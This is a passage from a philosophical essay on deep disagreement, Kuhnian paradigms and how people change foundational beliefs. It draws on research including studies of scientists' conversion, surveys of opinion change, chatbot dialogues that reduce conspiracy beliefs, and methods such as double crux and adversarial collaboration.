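The theories overlap, because a principle such as "my senses are reliable" could also be a hinge. They differ over whether anyone can justify such a commitment. Lynch allows a circular justification. Pritchard thinks hinges have no rational basis, whereas the philosopher Crispin Wright holds that we are entitled to trust them. Fogelin's abortion example does not fit Lynch's theory well, since "the foetus is a person" is not a principle about evidence.

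### Persuasion and conversion

Fogelin and Kuhn both describe people who argue from within a framework, and both say that argument gives way to persuasion. Wittgenstein may have influenced them both. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Stanley Cavell introduced Kuhn to Wittgenstein's works when they were colleagues at Berkeley. But Kuhn was already writing about persuasion and conversion in 1962, seven years before *On Certainty* appeared.

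Kuhn and Fogelin mean different things by "persuasion". The philosopher David Hitchcock (2020), in *Deep disagreement as intellectual colonialism*, points out that Kuhn claims only that neither side can prove its theory superior. In his postscript, Kuhn counts appeals to shared values such as accuracy and simplicity as part of persuasion, and these can be good reasons. Fogelin makes the stronger claim that the conditions for argument do not exist. He never explains what persuasion involves, but he contrasts it with giving reasons.

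Kuhn also distinguishes persuasion from conversion, which comes later. Scientists who have learned to translate the other side's terms may be persuaded to accept its theory. They are converted when they stop translating and begin to think in the new terms. A chemist would be persuaded but not yet converted if he had decided that Lavoisier was right about combustion but still had to remind himself that "oxygen" was what he used to call dephlogisticated air.

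In *Kuhn-Loss, Persuasion, and Incommensurability Again*, Patton shows how persuasion might work. When Einstein proposed that space is curved, many lay people scoffed, because what they meant by "space" could not curve. Patton thinks that simply insisting it does would have been useless. Someone could instead have asked them to set aside their usual idea of space, suppose that matter affects its curvature, and see whether this gave a simpler account of gravity and solved problems that Newton's theory could not. This gives a person who refuses to suppose that space is curved reasons to think it is, but not proof.

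Kuhn sounds closer to Fogelin when he compares scientific revolutions to political ones, but in the same chapter he allows that even each group's circular arguments for its own paradigm can persuade a doubter.

 

### Hitchcock's objection

Hitchcock heard Fogelin present the paper at a conference in Windsor, Ontario, in 1983. At the time he thought abortion was wrong, because he believed that a foetus becomes a person with a right to life at some stage before birth. He did not recognise himself in the talk of immortal souls. He knew the basic facts about how an embryo develops and was committed to the human rights in international law, so he thought he belonged to the same moral world as everyone else in the room. Hitchcock writes that he resented being told that his view came from a different form of life and that nobody could reason with him about it.

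Fogelin admitted that he might not be representing the position well and that his heart was not in it. Hitchcock notes that Fogelin did not describe the form of life behind the opposite view.

Hitchcock's main argument is that people never know when they have run out of arguments. He takes it from D. M. Adams, who advised hospitals on ethical questions. Adams imagined a young woman in a persistent vegetative or minimally conscious state, whose husband and parents disagree about whether to stop feeding her artificially. They may still agree on some more basic point, but they can discover this only by continuing to talk. Hitchcock concludes that people are never justified in deciding that a disagreement is deep and turning to persuasion without reasons. *Deep Disagreement and Informal logic* (Lugg, 1986) contains an early version of this reply. Lugg suggested that people can reach shared beliefs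 by arguing, and don't only need them beforehand.

Hitchcock also questions the oracle example. If someone asks an oracle what temperature water boils at, we could suggest putting a thermometer in a pan, and invite them to get the oracle's approval first if necessary. Before trying to change their mind, we could ask why they trust the oracle, and on which subjects. They could ask us the same about physics. Even if no one changes their mind, each side will understand the other better, which is one of the uses of argument.

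Finally, Hitchcock objects on moral grounds that deciding someone is beyond argument means dismissing their reasons without hearing them, and so failing to respect them as a person. He calls this intellectual colonialism when colonisers do it to indigenous people, as in Wittgenstein's remark about missionaries.

Hitchcock's argument about running out of arguments is strong against anyone who diagnoses a deep disagreement early. It shows that we cannot be sure when we are in a deep disagreement, but not that such disagreements never occur, so it does not support his view that we should reject the diagnosis "even as a possibility". People also have good reasons to stop arguing before they are certain that nothing is left to say. For example, a family at a hospital may have to decide by Friday. People who stop arguing can vote, compromise or leave the matter alone rather than manipulate each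 other. Hitchcock allows that Fogelin may not have been recommending persuasion without reasons.

Calling someone's view a paradigm carries some of the same risks. Helen might decide that Martin rejects her trial because he believes in traditional medicine, and never learn that he objects to how the doctors chose the patients. She would be repeating Fogelin's mistake of inferring a person's reasons from the kind of person who usually holds the view. Converse's surveys suggest that such inferences about ordinary voters are often wrong.

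Hitchcock's other objections apply less to Kuhn. If Helen thinks Martin has a paradigm in Kuhn's sense, she has grounds to learn his terms and keep offering reasons, because Kuhn thought reasons could persuade someone in Martin's position. She should also suppose that she has a paradigm herself. But people who borrow only premise 4, and forget what Kuhn said about translation and good reasons, end up very close to Fogelin's diagnosis. They may also apply it only to their opponents.

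### Can reasons change a hinge?

Pritchard accepts that people hold hinge commitments without reasons, but argues that they can still settle disagreements about these commitments rationally. He thinks every hinge expresses what he calls the über hinge commitment, the general commitment that we are not radically mistaken in our beliefs. Which particular hinges express it depends on what else a person believes. For example, I am certain that I have never been to the moon because I know how rare space travel is. If such trips became common, I might wonder whether my parents had taken me there as a child, much as Pritchard isn't quite sure that he has never been to Norwich.

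A hinge commitment can therefore change when the beliefs around it change, and people can revise those beliefs for ordinary good reasons. Pritchard calls this a "side-on" way of resolving the dispute. Suppose someone is certain that each person's soul arrives at conception. Arguing directly against that certainty will probably fail. But the person may learn that an embryo can split into identical twins several days after conception, and begin to wonder when the second soul arrived. The process is slow and can change either person's commitments, including those of the person who started it.

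Pritchard also argues that people in a deep disagreement will always have some common ground to start from. Like Davidson, he thinks we can understand other people only if we assume that most of their beliefs are true. Two people who understand each other must therefore share many beliefs, and some hinges too. He concludes that deep disagreements may be very hard to resolve in practice but are resolvable in principle.

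*Against Pritchard's refutation of epistemic relativism* (Gariazzo, 2025) replies that the beliefs people need in order to understand each other may not be the ones they need in order to agree. Davidson's argument requires them to share many beliefs about things they can both observe, and most of their basic logic. Two people can share all of this and still have no common way to decide whether abortion should be legal.

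Gariazzo accepts that the side-on method can work, as it might have with Bellarmine had he lived to see later astronomical evidence. But he thinks it works only if the person has two commitments that do not conflict at first, new information brings them into conflict, and the person is already disposed to prioritize the one the information supports. Martin meets these conditions if he trusts both herbal tradition and a trial on patients whom a herbalist picks, and would follow the trial over tradition if they conflicted.

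Pritchard could say that a rational person is always open to evidence in the right way. In 2011 he required the parties to a deep disagreement to be "truth-seekers", who respond to evidence more or less as today's scientists do. Gariazzo objects that this assumes what Pritchard has to prove, because it excludes by definition anyone whose standards are really different. In more recent papers, Pritchard requires only that the parties be broadly rational, not incoherent or dogmatic. But people can be open to good reasons in that sense and still disagree about which reasons are good.

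This seems to me the better side of the argument, though Gariazzo overstates what he has shown.

 

He imagines disputes in which the side-on method cannot be used, and infers that many deep disagreements cannot be resolved rationally. Imagined cases are enough to refute Pritchard's claim about all deep disagreements, but we can't learn from them how many real disagreements are like this.

Disputes about values are the most likely to resist factual evidence. Pritchard now thinks that deep disagreements always concern, at least indirectly, a question of value that matters greatly to the parties' lives. Gariazzo notes that if a basic value has no bearing on what someone believes about the facts, no factual discovery will change it. The dispute about private schools may involve such a value. By contrast, the twins example works only because the belief about souls includes a claim about when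 souls arrive.

### Is deep disagreement one thing?

Melchior thinks philosophers should stop using the term "deep disagreement." It can mean a disagreement about a profound question or one that is very hard to resolve, and Fogelin's essay shifts between the two. Fogelin defined deep disagreements by the lack of a shared background, but people who argue about abortion or quotas can usually appeal to moral principles they share. Arroyo (2024), in *What are Deep Disagreements?*, similarly finds two models in the essay, which Fogelin seems to have combined without noticing.

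According to Melchior, later writers made matters worse by treating "deep disagreement" like "knowledge" or "truth". Philosophers can test a definition of knowledge against cases because people already use the word and mostly agree about clear examples. Fogelin invented the term "deep disagreement", so it has no ordinary usage, and writers do not even agree on the typical cases. Richard Feldman, who had philosophical questions in mind, argued that both sides could resolve a deep disagreement by suspending judgement. That advice is sensible for many philosophical puzzles, but much less so for a geologist and a creationist who disagree about the age of the earth.

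A defender could say that the hinge theory and Lynch's theory try to explain which part of the shared background is missing when argument fails, rather than to define deep disagreement. Melchior replies that different things may be missing in different disputes, so the theories need not compete. He would rather study disagreements about hinges, disagreements about principles of evidence and rationally irresolvable disagreements separately. His answer is a good reason to stop looking for a single theory, but a weaker reason to give up the term "deep disagreement", since a loose label can still be useful for collecting cases. Kuhn faced a similar complaint about "paradigm" and kept the word, but gave its narrow sense a separate name.

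In the master's thesis *What's So Deep about Deep Disagreement?*, Swithin Thomas (2022) also recommends dropping the term "deep disagreement", but for a different reason. People usually call a disagreement deep because it concerns the parties' fundamental commitments. Thomas argues that neither of the two features that supposedly make a commitment fundamental picks out a special class of commitments.

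The first mark of a fundamental commitment is that it produces many of a person's other beliefs. Thomas replies that people can trust the Bible completely and still disagree about the age of the earth. One believer may think the Bible contains no claims about geology, and another that it leaves open how long the creation took. A third may think God made a young earth that looks old. Likewise, the philosopher Judith Thomson granted for the sake of argument that a foetus is a person with a right to life, and still defended abortion. When someone cites the Bible as the reason for twenty beliefs, it does not follow that trusting the Bible led them to all twenty.

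This is a serious objection to both premise 2 of the paradigm model and Fogelin's fifth step. But a commitment can help to produce a belief without being enough by itself. For example, trust in the Bible, together with a literal reading of it, may well explain why someone thinks the earth is young. Thomas accepts that the two beliefs may often go together, but says that this would be an empirical finding that needs its own explanation. The paradigm model makes an empirical claim, so its defenders should look for such findings.

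The second mark is that reasons come to an end at a fundamental commitment. Thomas thinks that people who really disagree about a claim must share some idea of what would count for or against it. Even a believer should see a problem if a holy book said that everyone has a visible duck on their head. The parties may currently have no reason that both accept, but the same is true of many everyday disagreements that nobody calls deep. A girl who has always found her father honest may disagree about his character with adults who know him as a liar, and someone who trusts a newspaper may have forgotten why.

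Lynch could answer that his third condition is stricter than this. The girl and the adults can settle their disagreement by checking whether what the father says is true, because they agree about how to recognise a liar. In a deep disagreement, the parties have no agreed way of checking. Whether the dispute about the age of the earth is like that depends on the believer. A person who explains away every apparent error in the Bible leaves little to check. But believers have changed their minds about astronomy while still trusting the Bible. As Thomas points out, they once took it to say that the sun goes round the earth, and few do now.

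## How people change their foundational assumptions

If people's assumptions work like Kuhn's paradigms, people should rarely revise a foundational assumption, because their other assumptions protect it. When they do, they should change several together, after problems have built up that the old outlook could not handle. It should be unusual for people to change one belief and keep most of the others, as believers did when they accepted that the earth goes round the sun but kept most of their religion. Some people will never change, so an outlook may disappear only when a younger generation takes over.

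Patton illustrates why Kuhn expected several assumptions to change together. A scientist who has learned that electricity is only a fluid will find it hard to recognise a dry battery as a source of electricity. He first has to revise several connected beliefs about what electricity is and how people can produce it. Kuhn thought younger scientists usually make such changes first, less because of age than because they are less committed to the old paradigm.

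### Planck's remark

The German physicist Max Planck wrote in his autobiography that a new scientific truth triumphs because its opponents eventually die, not because anyone convinces them. Clerestory's *Walking the Planck* (2020) quotes another version, in which he adds that "it rarely happens that Saul becomes Paul". Kuhn repeated the remark in 1962, though he also thought that most scientists can be won over in one way or another.

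Planck was complaining about the reception of his early work on heat, but that reception is a poor example of his rule. Peter Messeri, who reviewed the evidence in a 1988 study of geologists, notes that other physicists accepted the work within little more than ten years. Wilhelm Ostwald, a leader of the opposition, was only five years older than Planck, while Ludwig Boltzmann, who helped persuade the others, was fourteen years older.

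In 1978 the philosopher David Hull and two colleagues tested Planck's remark on British scientists' response to Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* (1859). They compared each scientist's age with the date he accepted in print that species evolve. According to Hektoen International, an online journal of medicine and the humanities, they followed the written opinions of 78 scientists until 1869 and found that age had no influence. In Messeri's slightly different summary, age did not predict how soon scientists accepted evolution among the large majority who had done so by 1869, but the few who still rejected it were almost ten years older on average. Planck's remark therefore describes the last opponents fairly well, but they were too few to explain how the theory won. Many of the converts also accepted evolution without accepting natural selection as its main cause.

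McCann studied chemical papers from 1760 to 1795 and found that younger authors were more likely to use Lavoisier's theory of combustion. But the first converts, in the 1770s, were middle-aged men who knew Lavoisier well. Age began to matter only after 1785, when most chemists were changing their minds anyway.

Messeri found an even clearer reversal among 96 North American earth scientists in the 1960s, when geologists came to accept that the continents move. Those who had adopted the idea by 1963 were on average nineteen years further into their careers than those who had not. Younger scientists adopted it faster only after 1966, when new evidence from the sea floor had made it respectable. Messeri argues that supporting a theory your colleagues think absurd can damage your career, and that established scientists are better placed to take the risk. Once the risk has gone, young scientists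 adopt the theory faster because they have less to unlearn.

All three studies concern theories that were eventually accepted. They would miss any good theory that older scientists had permanently suppressed, because it would not appear on a list of scientific revolutions.

Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin avoided this problem in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019) by starting with deaths instead of successful theories. They identified 452 eminent American life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still doing research, half of them aged 61 or younger. They used keywords, titles and abstracts to find the 3,076 narrow subfields in which these scientists had recently published, and compared them with 31,142 similar subfields whose leading scientist had not died.

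After a star scientist died, their former co-authors published 20.7 per cent fewer papers in the subfield than expected from the comparison, while everyone else published 8.6 per cent more. Within five years, newcomers had made up for the drop in the co-authors' papers. Most of the newcomers came from other fields and drew on different earlier research. Their papers were unusually likely to be highly cited.

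The study supports Planck less than it appears to, because it measured who published, not what they believed. The co-authors may have written less because they had lost a colleague and a source of ideas. Azoulay and colleagues also found little sign that the stars had kept outsiders away by controlling grants or journals. Outsiders seem to have been reluctant to challenge a famous scientist who could respond. They already had different ideas, so those ideas did not have to come from a new generation. Azoulay and colleagues add that they studied ordinary research within a settled framework, and that earlier tests of Planck's remark on paradigm shifts had found little support for it.

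A comparable finding about language is relevant because, according to the paradigm model, assumptions shape what people mean by their words. Kamath, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic change in adults is not primarily a generational phenomenon*, examined 7.9 million speeches from the American Congress between 1873 and 2010 and traced more than 100 words whose meanings changed during that time. Older speakers took up the new meanings slightly later than younger ones, but still quickly, and sometimes they led the change. A politician can use a word in a new way without accepting a new outlook, but the result makes it harder to believe that adults are stuck with the concepts they grew up with.

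### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

Scientists have a professional duty to follow evidence, so we may learn little about other people from how scientists change their assumptions. Belief in conspiracy theories should be harder to change with evidence, because a believer can treat missing evidence as a sign that the conspirators hid it well. Many psychologists also think people hold such beliefs to satisfy a need for certainty or control.

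Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, suspected that earlier attempts to change conspiracy beliefs had failed because nobody had answered the believers' own reasons. They asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed in, give their evidence for it, and rate their confidence in it from 0 to 100. Each person then exchanged three rounds of messages with the AI model GPT-4 Turbo, which took about eight minutes. The chatbot tried to refute the evidence given by a randomly chosen majority, and discussed a neutral subject with the others. Everyone knew they were talking to an AI.

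The table shows how much more belief fell among people whose theory the chatbot had argued against than among the control group, using the figures published in 2024.

| Group | Extra fall in belief (points out of 100) |
| --- | --- |
| First experiment | 16.8 |
| Second experiment | 12.3 |
| People who believed theories about the COVID-19 pandemic | 11.8 |
| People who believed there was fraud in the 2020 presidential election | 10.6 |
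| The tenth of participants who most readily believed conspiracy theories in general | 9.1 |
| People who rated the theory as most important to their view of the world | 5.8 |

In the first experiment, 27 per cent of the people who had discussed their theory ended up doubting it more than they believed it, compared with 2 per cent of the control group. The researchers contacted participants again after ten days and after two months and found no significant rebound in belief.

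By June 2026 the journal *Science*, which had published the study, had attached a warning to it. Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the researchers had applied their rules for excluding participants inconsistently, and that a programming error had added spurious rows to the public data. These errors do not seem to have produced the effect. In September 2026 Costello, Pennycook and Rand released corrected data. The main analyses now cover 2,044 believers instead of 2,190, and belief still falls by about 20 per cent on average. In *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, the political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the result in two independent experiments at Dartmouth College.

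Other experiments have tried to find out why conversations with AI reduce belief in conspiracy theories. Dollman (2025), in *Debunkbot Analysis*, considers the tailored conversation an important advance because earlier research on corrections had to rely mostly on fixed texts. *Just the facts* varied the conversations in eight ways with 1,297 people, and the effect survived most of the changes. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* found that it also survived when people thought they were talking to a human. It is therefore unlikely that people simply deferred to a machine, although in the original study those who trusted AI more changed their minds more.

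Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, made a comparison that bears more directly on the paradigm model. They recruited 1,802 Republicans who believed that fraud had affected the 2020 election. In one version, the chatbot tailored its information to the person's claims, and in another it also fitted its arguments to the person's values. Both versions reduced belief in the fraud, with no significant difference between them. If the two sides had been arguing from different paradigms, appealing to the believer's own values should have helped. But the chatbot could apparently persuade people with facts about vote counts, which they already regarded as relevant.

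### Were these beliefs foundational?

The belief that officials rigged an election is a conclusion about an event, not a standard for judging other claims. By listing their evidence, participants showed that they held the theory for reasons they expected other people to recognise. A chatbot that refuted the evidence was therefore arguing by a standard they already accepted. The experiments show that many conspiracy beliefs are less resistant to counterevidence than psychologists had thought, but not what happens when people dispute the standard itself.

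General distrust of official sources is a better candidate for a foundational assumption, since people use it to decide what to believe about vaccines, elections and much else. Two of the 2024 results suggest that this distrust is harder to change. The conversation had less effect on people who trusted institutions less. After arguing about one theory, people in the first experiment also lowered their belief in other common conspiracy theories, but only by about 3 points. The effect was also weakest among those who said the theory mattered most to their view of the world. Premise 2 predicts this pattern, although the estimate for that group is rough, and the true effect could be anywhere between almost nothing and 11 points.

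In *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues tested much more deeply rooted beliefs. Antisemitic conspiracy theories have been central to prejudice against Jews for centuries and are tied to religious and ethnic identity, yet short conversations with AI also reduced belief in them. But someone who becomes less sure that Jews control the banks may still dislike Jews.

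A change of mind does not show that a person has reasoned well. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) report four experiments in which 3,996 Americans talked with chatbots told to argue for or against a conspiracy theory the participant was undecided about. The chatbots could raise belief substantially as well as lower it, and the researchers found no consistent advantage for the truth. People who had heard the case for the conspiracy even rated the chatbot as more informative. However, large changes of mind were more common in the direction of the truth, and a later correction reversed the false persuasion. The participants responded to what looked like evidence and often could not tell whether it was sound. This is a problem for the claim that people's outlooks keep them from responding to evidence, but it does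 not support the hope that long arguments will end in agreement on the truth.

It is also unclear whether people changed gradually or suddenly. The average fall of 17 points could mean that everyone became slightly less confident, or that confidence fell by 50 points in a third of the participants and stayed the same in the rest. The second pattern would look much more like a series of small paradigm shifts. Large changes probably account for a good part of the average, since 27 per cent of participants ended up as doubters.

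### Changes of religion and politics

A person who leaves a religion changes something close to a whole outlook. In *The Varieties of Religious Experience* (1902), the American psychologist William James distinguished sudden conversions from gradual ones. He thought even a sudden conversion could result from a long process the person was unaware of, as when a forgotten name comes back after we stop trying to remember it. This resembles Kuhn's account, in which anomalies accumulate until they cause a crisis. But James relied heavily on published memoirs and on questionnaires collected by other researchers, which favour people with striking stories.

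Converts also learn from their religious groups how to describe their conversions. The sociologist James Beckford found in the 1970s that Jehovah's Witnesses described theirs as slow and reasoned, which matches their organisation's teaching about how people come to the truth. Evangelical Christians, whose churches teach them to expect a moment of rebirth, more often report one. Converts' accounts are therefore poor evidence of how fast their beliefs changed.

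Surveys suggest that most people who leave a religion drift away gradually. In *Faith in Flux*, a 2009 Pew Research Center study, 71 per cent of former Catholics with no religion said one reason they left was that they had "just gradually drifted away". Most Americans who had left their childhood religion did so before the age of 24. A person who drifts away may never have encountered an anomaly. Kuhn said that scientists do not reject a paradigm without accepting another, but people can stop going to church without joining anything else.

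Friendships may do more than doctrines to change people's basic assumptions. In the early 1960s, John Lofland and Rodney Stark followed a small religious group in California whose beliefs almost everyone regarded as bizarre. They found that people who joined had usually formed close ties with members before fully accepting the teaching, and had weak ties outside the group. The converts had also been looking for religious answers to problems in their lives, so doctrine played some part. But many people have such problems, and few of them happened to make friends with a member.

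The best evidence that change is rare, as the model implies, comes from surveys that question the same people repeatedly. In 2020 the sociologists Kevin Kiley and Stephen Vaisey examined well over a hundred questions that Americans had answered three times over four years. If people were changing their minds, their second and third answers should have moved away from the first and stayed there. On most questions, their answers instead varied somewhat around a settled position. Kiley and Vaisey concluded that most adults seldom make lasting changes to their opinions, which implies that public opinion changes largely as older people die and younger ones replace them. Planck's remark may therefore fit the public better than it fits scientists.

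Their main exceptions were publicly debated questions, such as gay rights. American support for same-sex marriage rose from roughly a tenth to nearly half between 1988 and 2010. Dawn Baunach calculated that most of this rise came from people changing their minds rather than from younger people replacing older ones. Someone who thinks that marriage is by definition between a man and a woman has to revise a concept to change sides, which is about as close to changing a foundational assumption as survey questions can measure. But few of the millions who changed sides can have changed their religion or their views on tax at the same time. They changed one part of their outlook and kept the rest, as Laudan thought scientists do.

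### Three accounts of rational change

None of this settles whether people who change frameworks do so for good reasons. The philosopher Karl Popper thought that they can, and that Kuhn's readers had exaggerated the difficulty. In "The Myth of the Framework", an essay based on a 1960s lecture, he attacked the belief that people can't have a fruitful discussion unless they share a framework of basic assumptions.

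Popper begins with a story from the Greek historian Herodotus. The Persian king Darius asked some Greeks, who burned their dead, what he would have to pay them to eat their fathers' bodies. They answered that nothing would persuade them. He then asked some Callatians, an Indian people who did eat their dead, what payment they would accept to burn theirs, and they cried out in horror. The two groups did not agree, but Popper thought such a meeting could still be fruitful. Anyone who watched it might realise for the first time that a custom he took for a law of nature was only a custom. Popper believed that Greek philosophy owed much to such clashes. People who agree about nearly everything have a more pleasant discussion but learn less from it.

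In his main argument, Popper suggested criticizing a view by asking what follows from it and whether the person who holds it can accept those consequences. Helen would be doing this if she reminded Martin of the record of bloodletting. If we instead ask each side to justify its first principles, both soon run out of things to say, and people seem trapped in their frameworks.

This is a good reply to the claim that people with different frameworks have nothing to say to each other, but a weaker reply to the paradigm model. Popper counted a discussion as fruitful if people learned something from it, so a dispute can be fruitful for forty years without ending. The method also depends on people's willingness to look for faults in their own views, and Martin can always say that bloodletting was never part of his tradition.

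MacIntyre tried to explain how one side could win. He began with a 1977 essay on epistemological crises and developed his explanation in *Whose Justice? Which Rationality?* (1988). His starting point is an example from ordinary life, in which a man who believes his colleagues value him suddenly loses his job. The man finds that he has misread years of conversations, and he no longer knows which of his other judgements to trust. To recover, he needs a new account of what happened that also explains why he was so badly mistaken.

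MacIntyre thought that whole traditions of thought can go through the same thing:

1. A tradition has problems that its own followers recognise, and they make progress with them for a time.
2. Progress stops. Its methods produce only new contradictions, by the followers' own standards.
3. Some of the followers learn a rival tradition from the inside, as they would learn a second first language.
4. They find that the rival can solve the problems, and can also explain why their own tradition was bound to fail at that point.
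5. They then have reason, by the standards they started with, to accept that the rival is better.

A chemist who left phlogiston for oxygen could have reasoned this way. By the 1770s he already thought that chemistry should explain weight, and his own theory could explain it only with implausible additions. Lavoisier's theory explained the weights and why the old theory had seemed to work, since phlogiston was supposed to leave a burning body exactly when oxygen joined it.

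This is the most satisfying of the three accounts, because it allows one side to be rationally defeated without requiring a neutral standard. But few ordinary disputes meet its conditions. The losing side has to admit failure at step 2, and, as we have seen, political opponents seldom agree on what would count as failure. Step 3 takes years. MacIntyre moved from Marxism to Catholicism, but it was his job to master both. A defeated tradition can also survive indefinitely if its followers never learn the rival one well enough to see that they have lost.

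Kuhn's account suggests a better way for Helen to argue. She usually tells Martin that her trial found nothing. She could instead use her point that many patients improve anyway to explain why honest herbalists would come to believe in a useless remedy. If he accepts that this would happen with any remedy, good or bad, he can see his tradition's long record as much weaker evidence without thinking the herbalists were fools.

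*Image and Logic* (1997), by the historian of physics Peter Galison, describes how groups of physicists with very different training work together. Anthropologists had found that peoples with different beliefs can trade using a pidgin, a simple language with just enough words for trading, even if they disagree about what the goods mean or why anyone would want them. Galison thought that theorists, experimenters and engineers do the same, and called the places where this happens trading zones. During the Second World War, physicists and radio engineers developing radar at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had to find ways of calculating that both could use. The theorists learned to leave out most of their field theory and give the engineers the relation between a device's input and output.

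Galison also argued that these groups change at different times. Experimenters may keep the same instruments while the theory changes. He compared physics to a brick wall, which holds together because the joints in one row do not line up with those in the next. If he is right, some common ground always remains when one group goes through a revolution.

Helen and Martin could set up a small trading zone. They would need words for how much the knee hurts on a scale of ten and how many stairs he can climb, but they would not have to agree on whether it is damp. This might be enough to run a test or decide what to spend on the remedy. It would not change what either believes about medicine, and it depends on each wanting something from the other. The two sides in the private school dispute may want nothing from each other except surrender, though they could still bargain over free places for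 poor children.

### What people in a dispute can do

Kuhn advised learning the other side's language. The economist Bryan Caplan has proposed a way to check whether someone has done so, called the ideological Turing test. You write the case for your opponents' view and see whether they can tell it from one written by a real supporter. If they can, you have probably been arguing against a view they don't hold.

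There is little direct evidence that learning how an opponent uses words changes anyone's mind, but there is good evidence about a related practice. In experiments reported in 2020, Joshua Kalla and David Broockman sent canvassers to talk to thousands of American voters about unauthorised immigrants and transgender people. Some canvassers only gave arguments. Others also asked about the voter's own experiences, listened without judging, and told a story in return. The arguments alone had no detectable effect, whereas the exchange of stories produced small changes that lasted at least four months. This differs from the chatbot experiments, in which facts seemed to account for most of the effect. The most likely reason is that the conspiracy theorists had made factual claims that someone could answer, while the voters were being asked whom they were willing to include.

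A more deliberate technique is double crux, which the Center for Applied Rationality, a training organisation in California, taught at its workshops. If giving up a belief would change your mind about the main question, that belief is a crux. The two people first make their disagreement as specific as they can. Each then looks for their own cruxes, and they compare them until they find a claim they disagree about that is a crux for both. Arnold writes in *Noticing Frame Differences* that someone in a debate expects to defend one side, while someone using double crux may concentrate on how to change their own mind.

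Helen and Martin's double crux might be whether the remedy helps patients a herbalist has chosen. If it does, she will accept that it works, and if it doesn't, he will give it up. Another year of arguing about drug companies and the wisdom of tradition would not have changed either person's mind.

The evidence for double crux consists mostly of reports from people who like it. The method also assumes that a belief rests on one or two others. If Martin has six independent reasons for trusting the remedy, losing any one will lower his confidence only slightly, and he can truthfully say he has no crux. In a dispute about values, the search may end with a principle that one person accepts and the other does not, though they would then at least know that statistics won't settle the dispute.

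Once people have found a factual crux, they can agree on a test before anyone knows the result. Psychologists have tried this in what Daniel Kahneman called adversarial collaboration. Gary Latham and Miriam Erez had published conflicting results on whether people work harder towards goals they have helped to set. In the 1980s they designed experiments together, with a colleague they both trusted as mediator. They found that Latham had explained the reasons for an assigned goal to his participants, while Erez had only told hers what the goal was. That difference explained most of the conflict, and the dispute ended.

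Kahneman had a similar success shortly before his death. He had found that day-to-day happiness stops rising above a certain income, and Matthew Killingsworth had found that it keeps rising. In 2023, with Barbara Mellers as mediator, they reported that happiness levels off only among the least happy people. In both cases, the two sides resolved their disagreement because they shared nearly all their methods and had overlooked one detail.

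Supporters of two rival theories of consciousness agreed in advance on predictions that would distinguish the theories, and independent laboratories then recorded the brain activity of 256 people. The results, published in *Nature* in 2025, contradicted important predictions of both theories, but neither side gave up its theory. This would not have surprised Kuhn, since scientists can nearly always blame a failed prediction on something other than their basic assumptions. Still, critics of each theory could now point to a result that its supporters had agreed beforehand would count against it.

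People outside science have less reason to accept the result of a test they agreed to. In 1870 John Hampden, who believed that the earth is flat, bet Alfred Russel Wallace £500 that nobody could show that the surface of a canal was curved. They agreed on the place and the referee. Wallace set up markers at equal heights along six miles of water, and the middle one appeared higher than the line between the ends. The referee awarded him the money. Hampden rejected the verdict and spent years sending Wallace's wife, neighbours and learned societies abusive letters about him.

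In December 2024 an American pastor took several people from both sides of the flat-earth debate to Antarctica to see whether the sun stays up for 24 hours in midsummer, which most flat-earthers had denied. They saw that it does. Jeran Campanella, a well-known flat-earther on the trip, said on camera that he had been wrong about the sun. Others who had stayed at home said the footage was fake.
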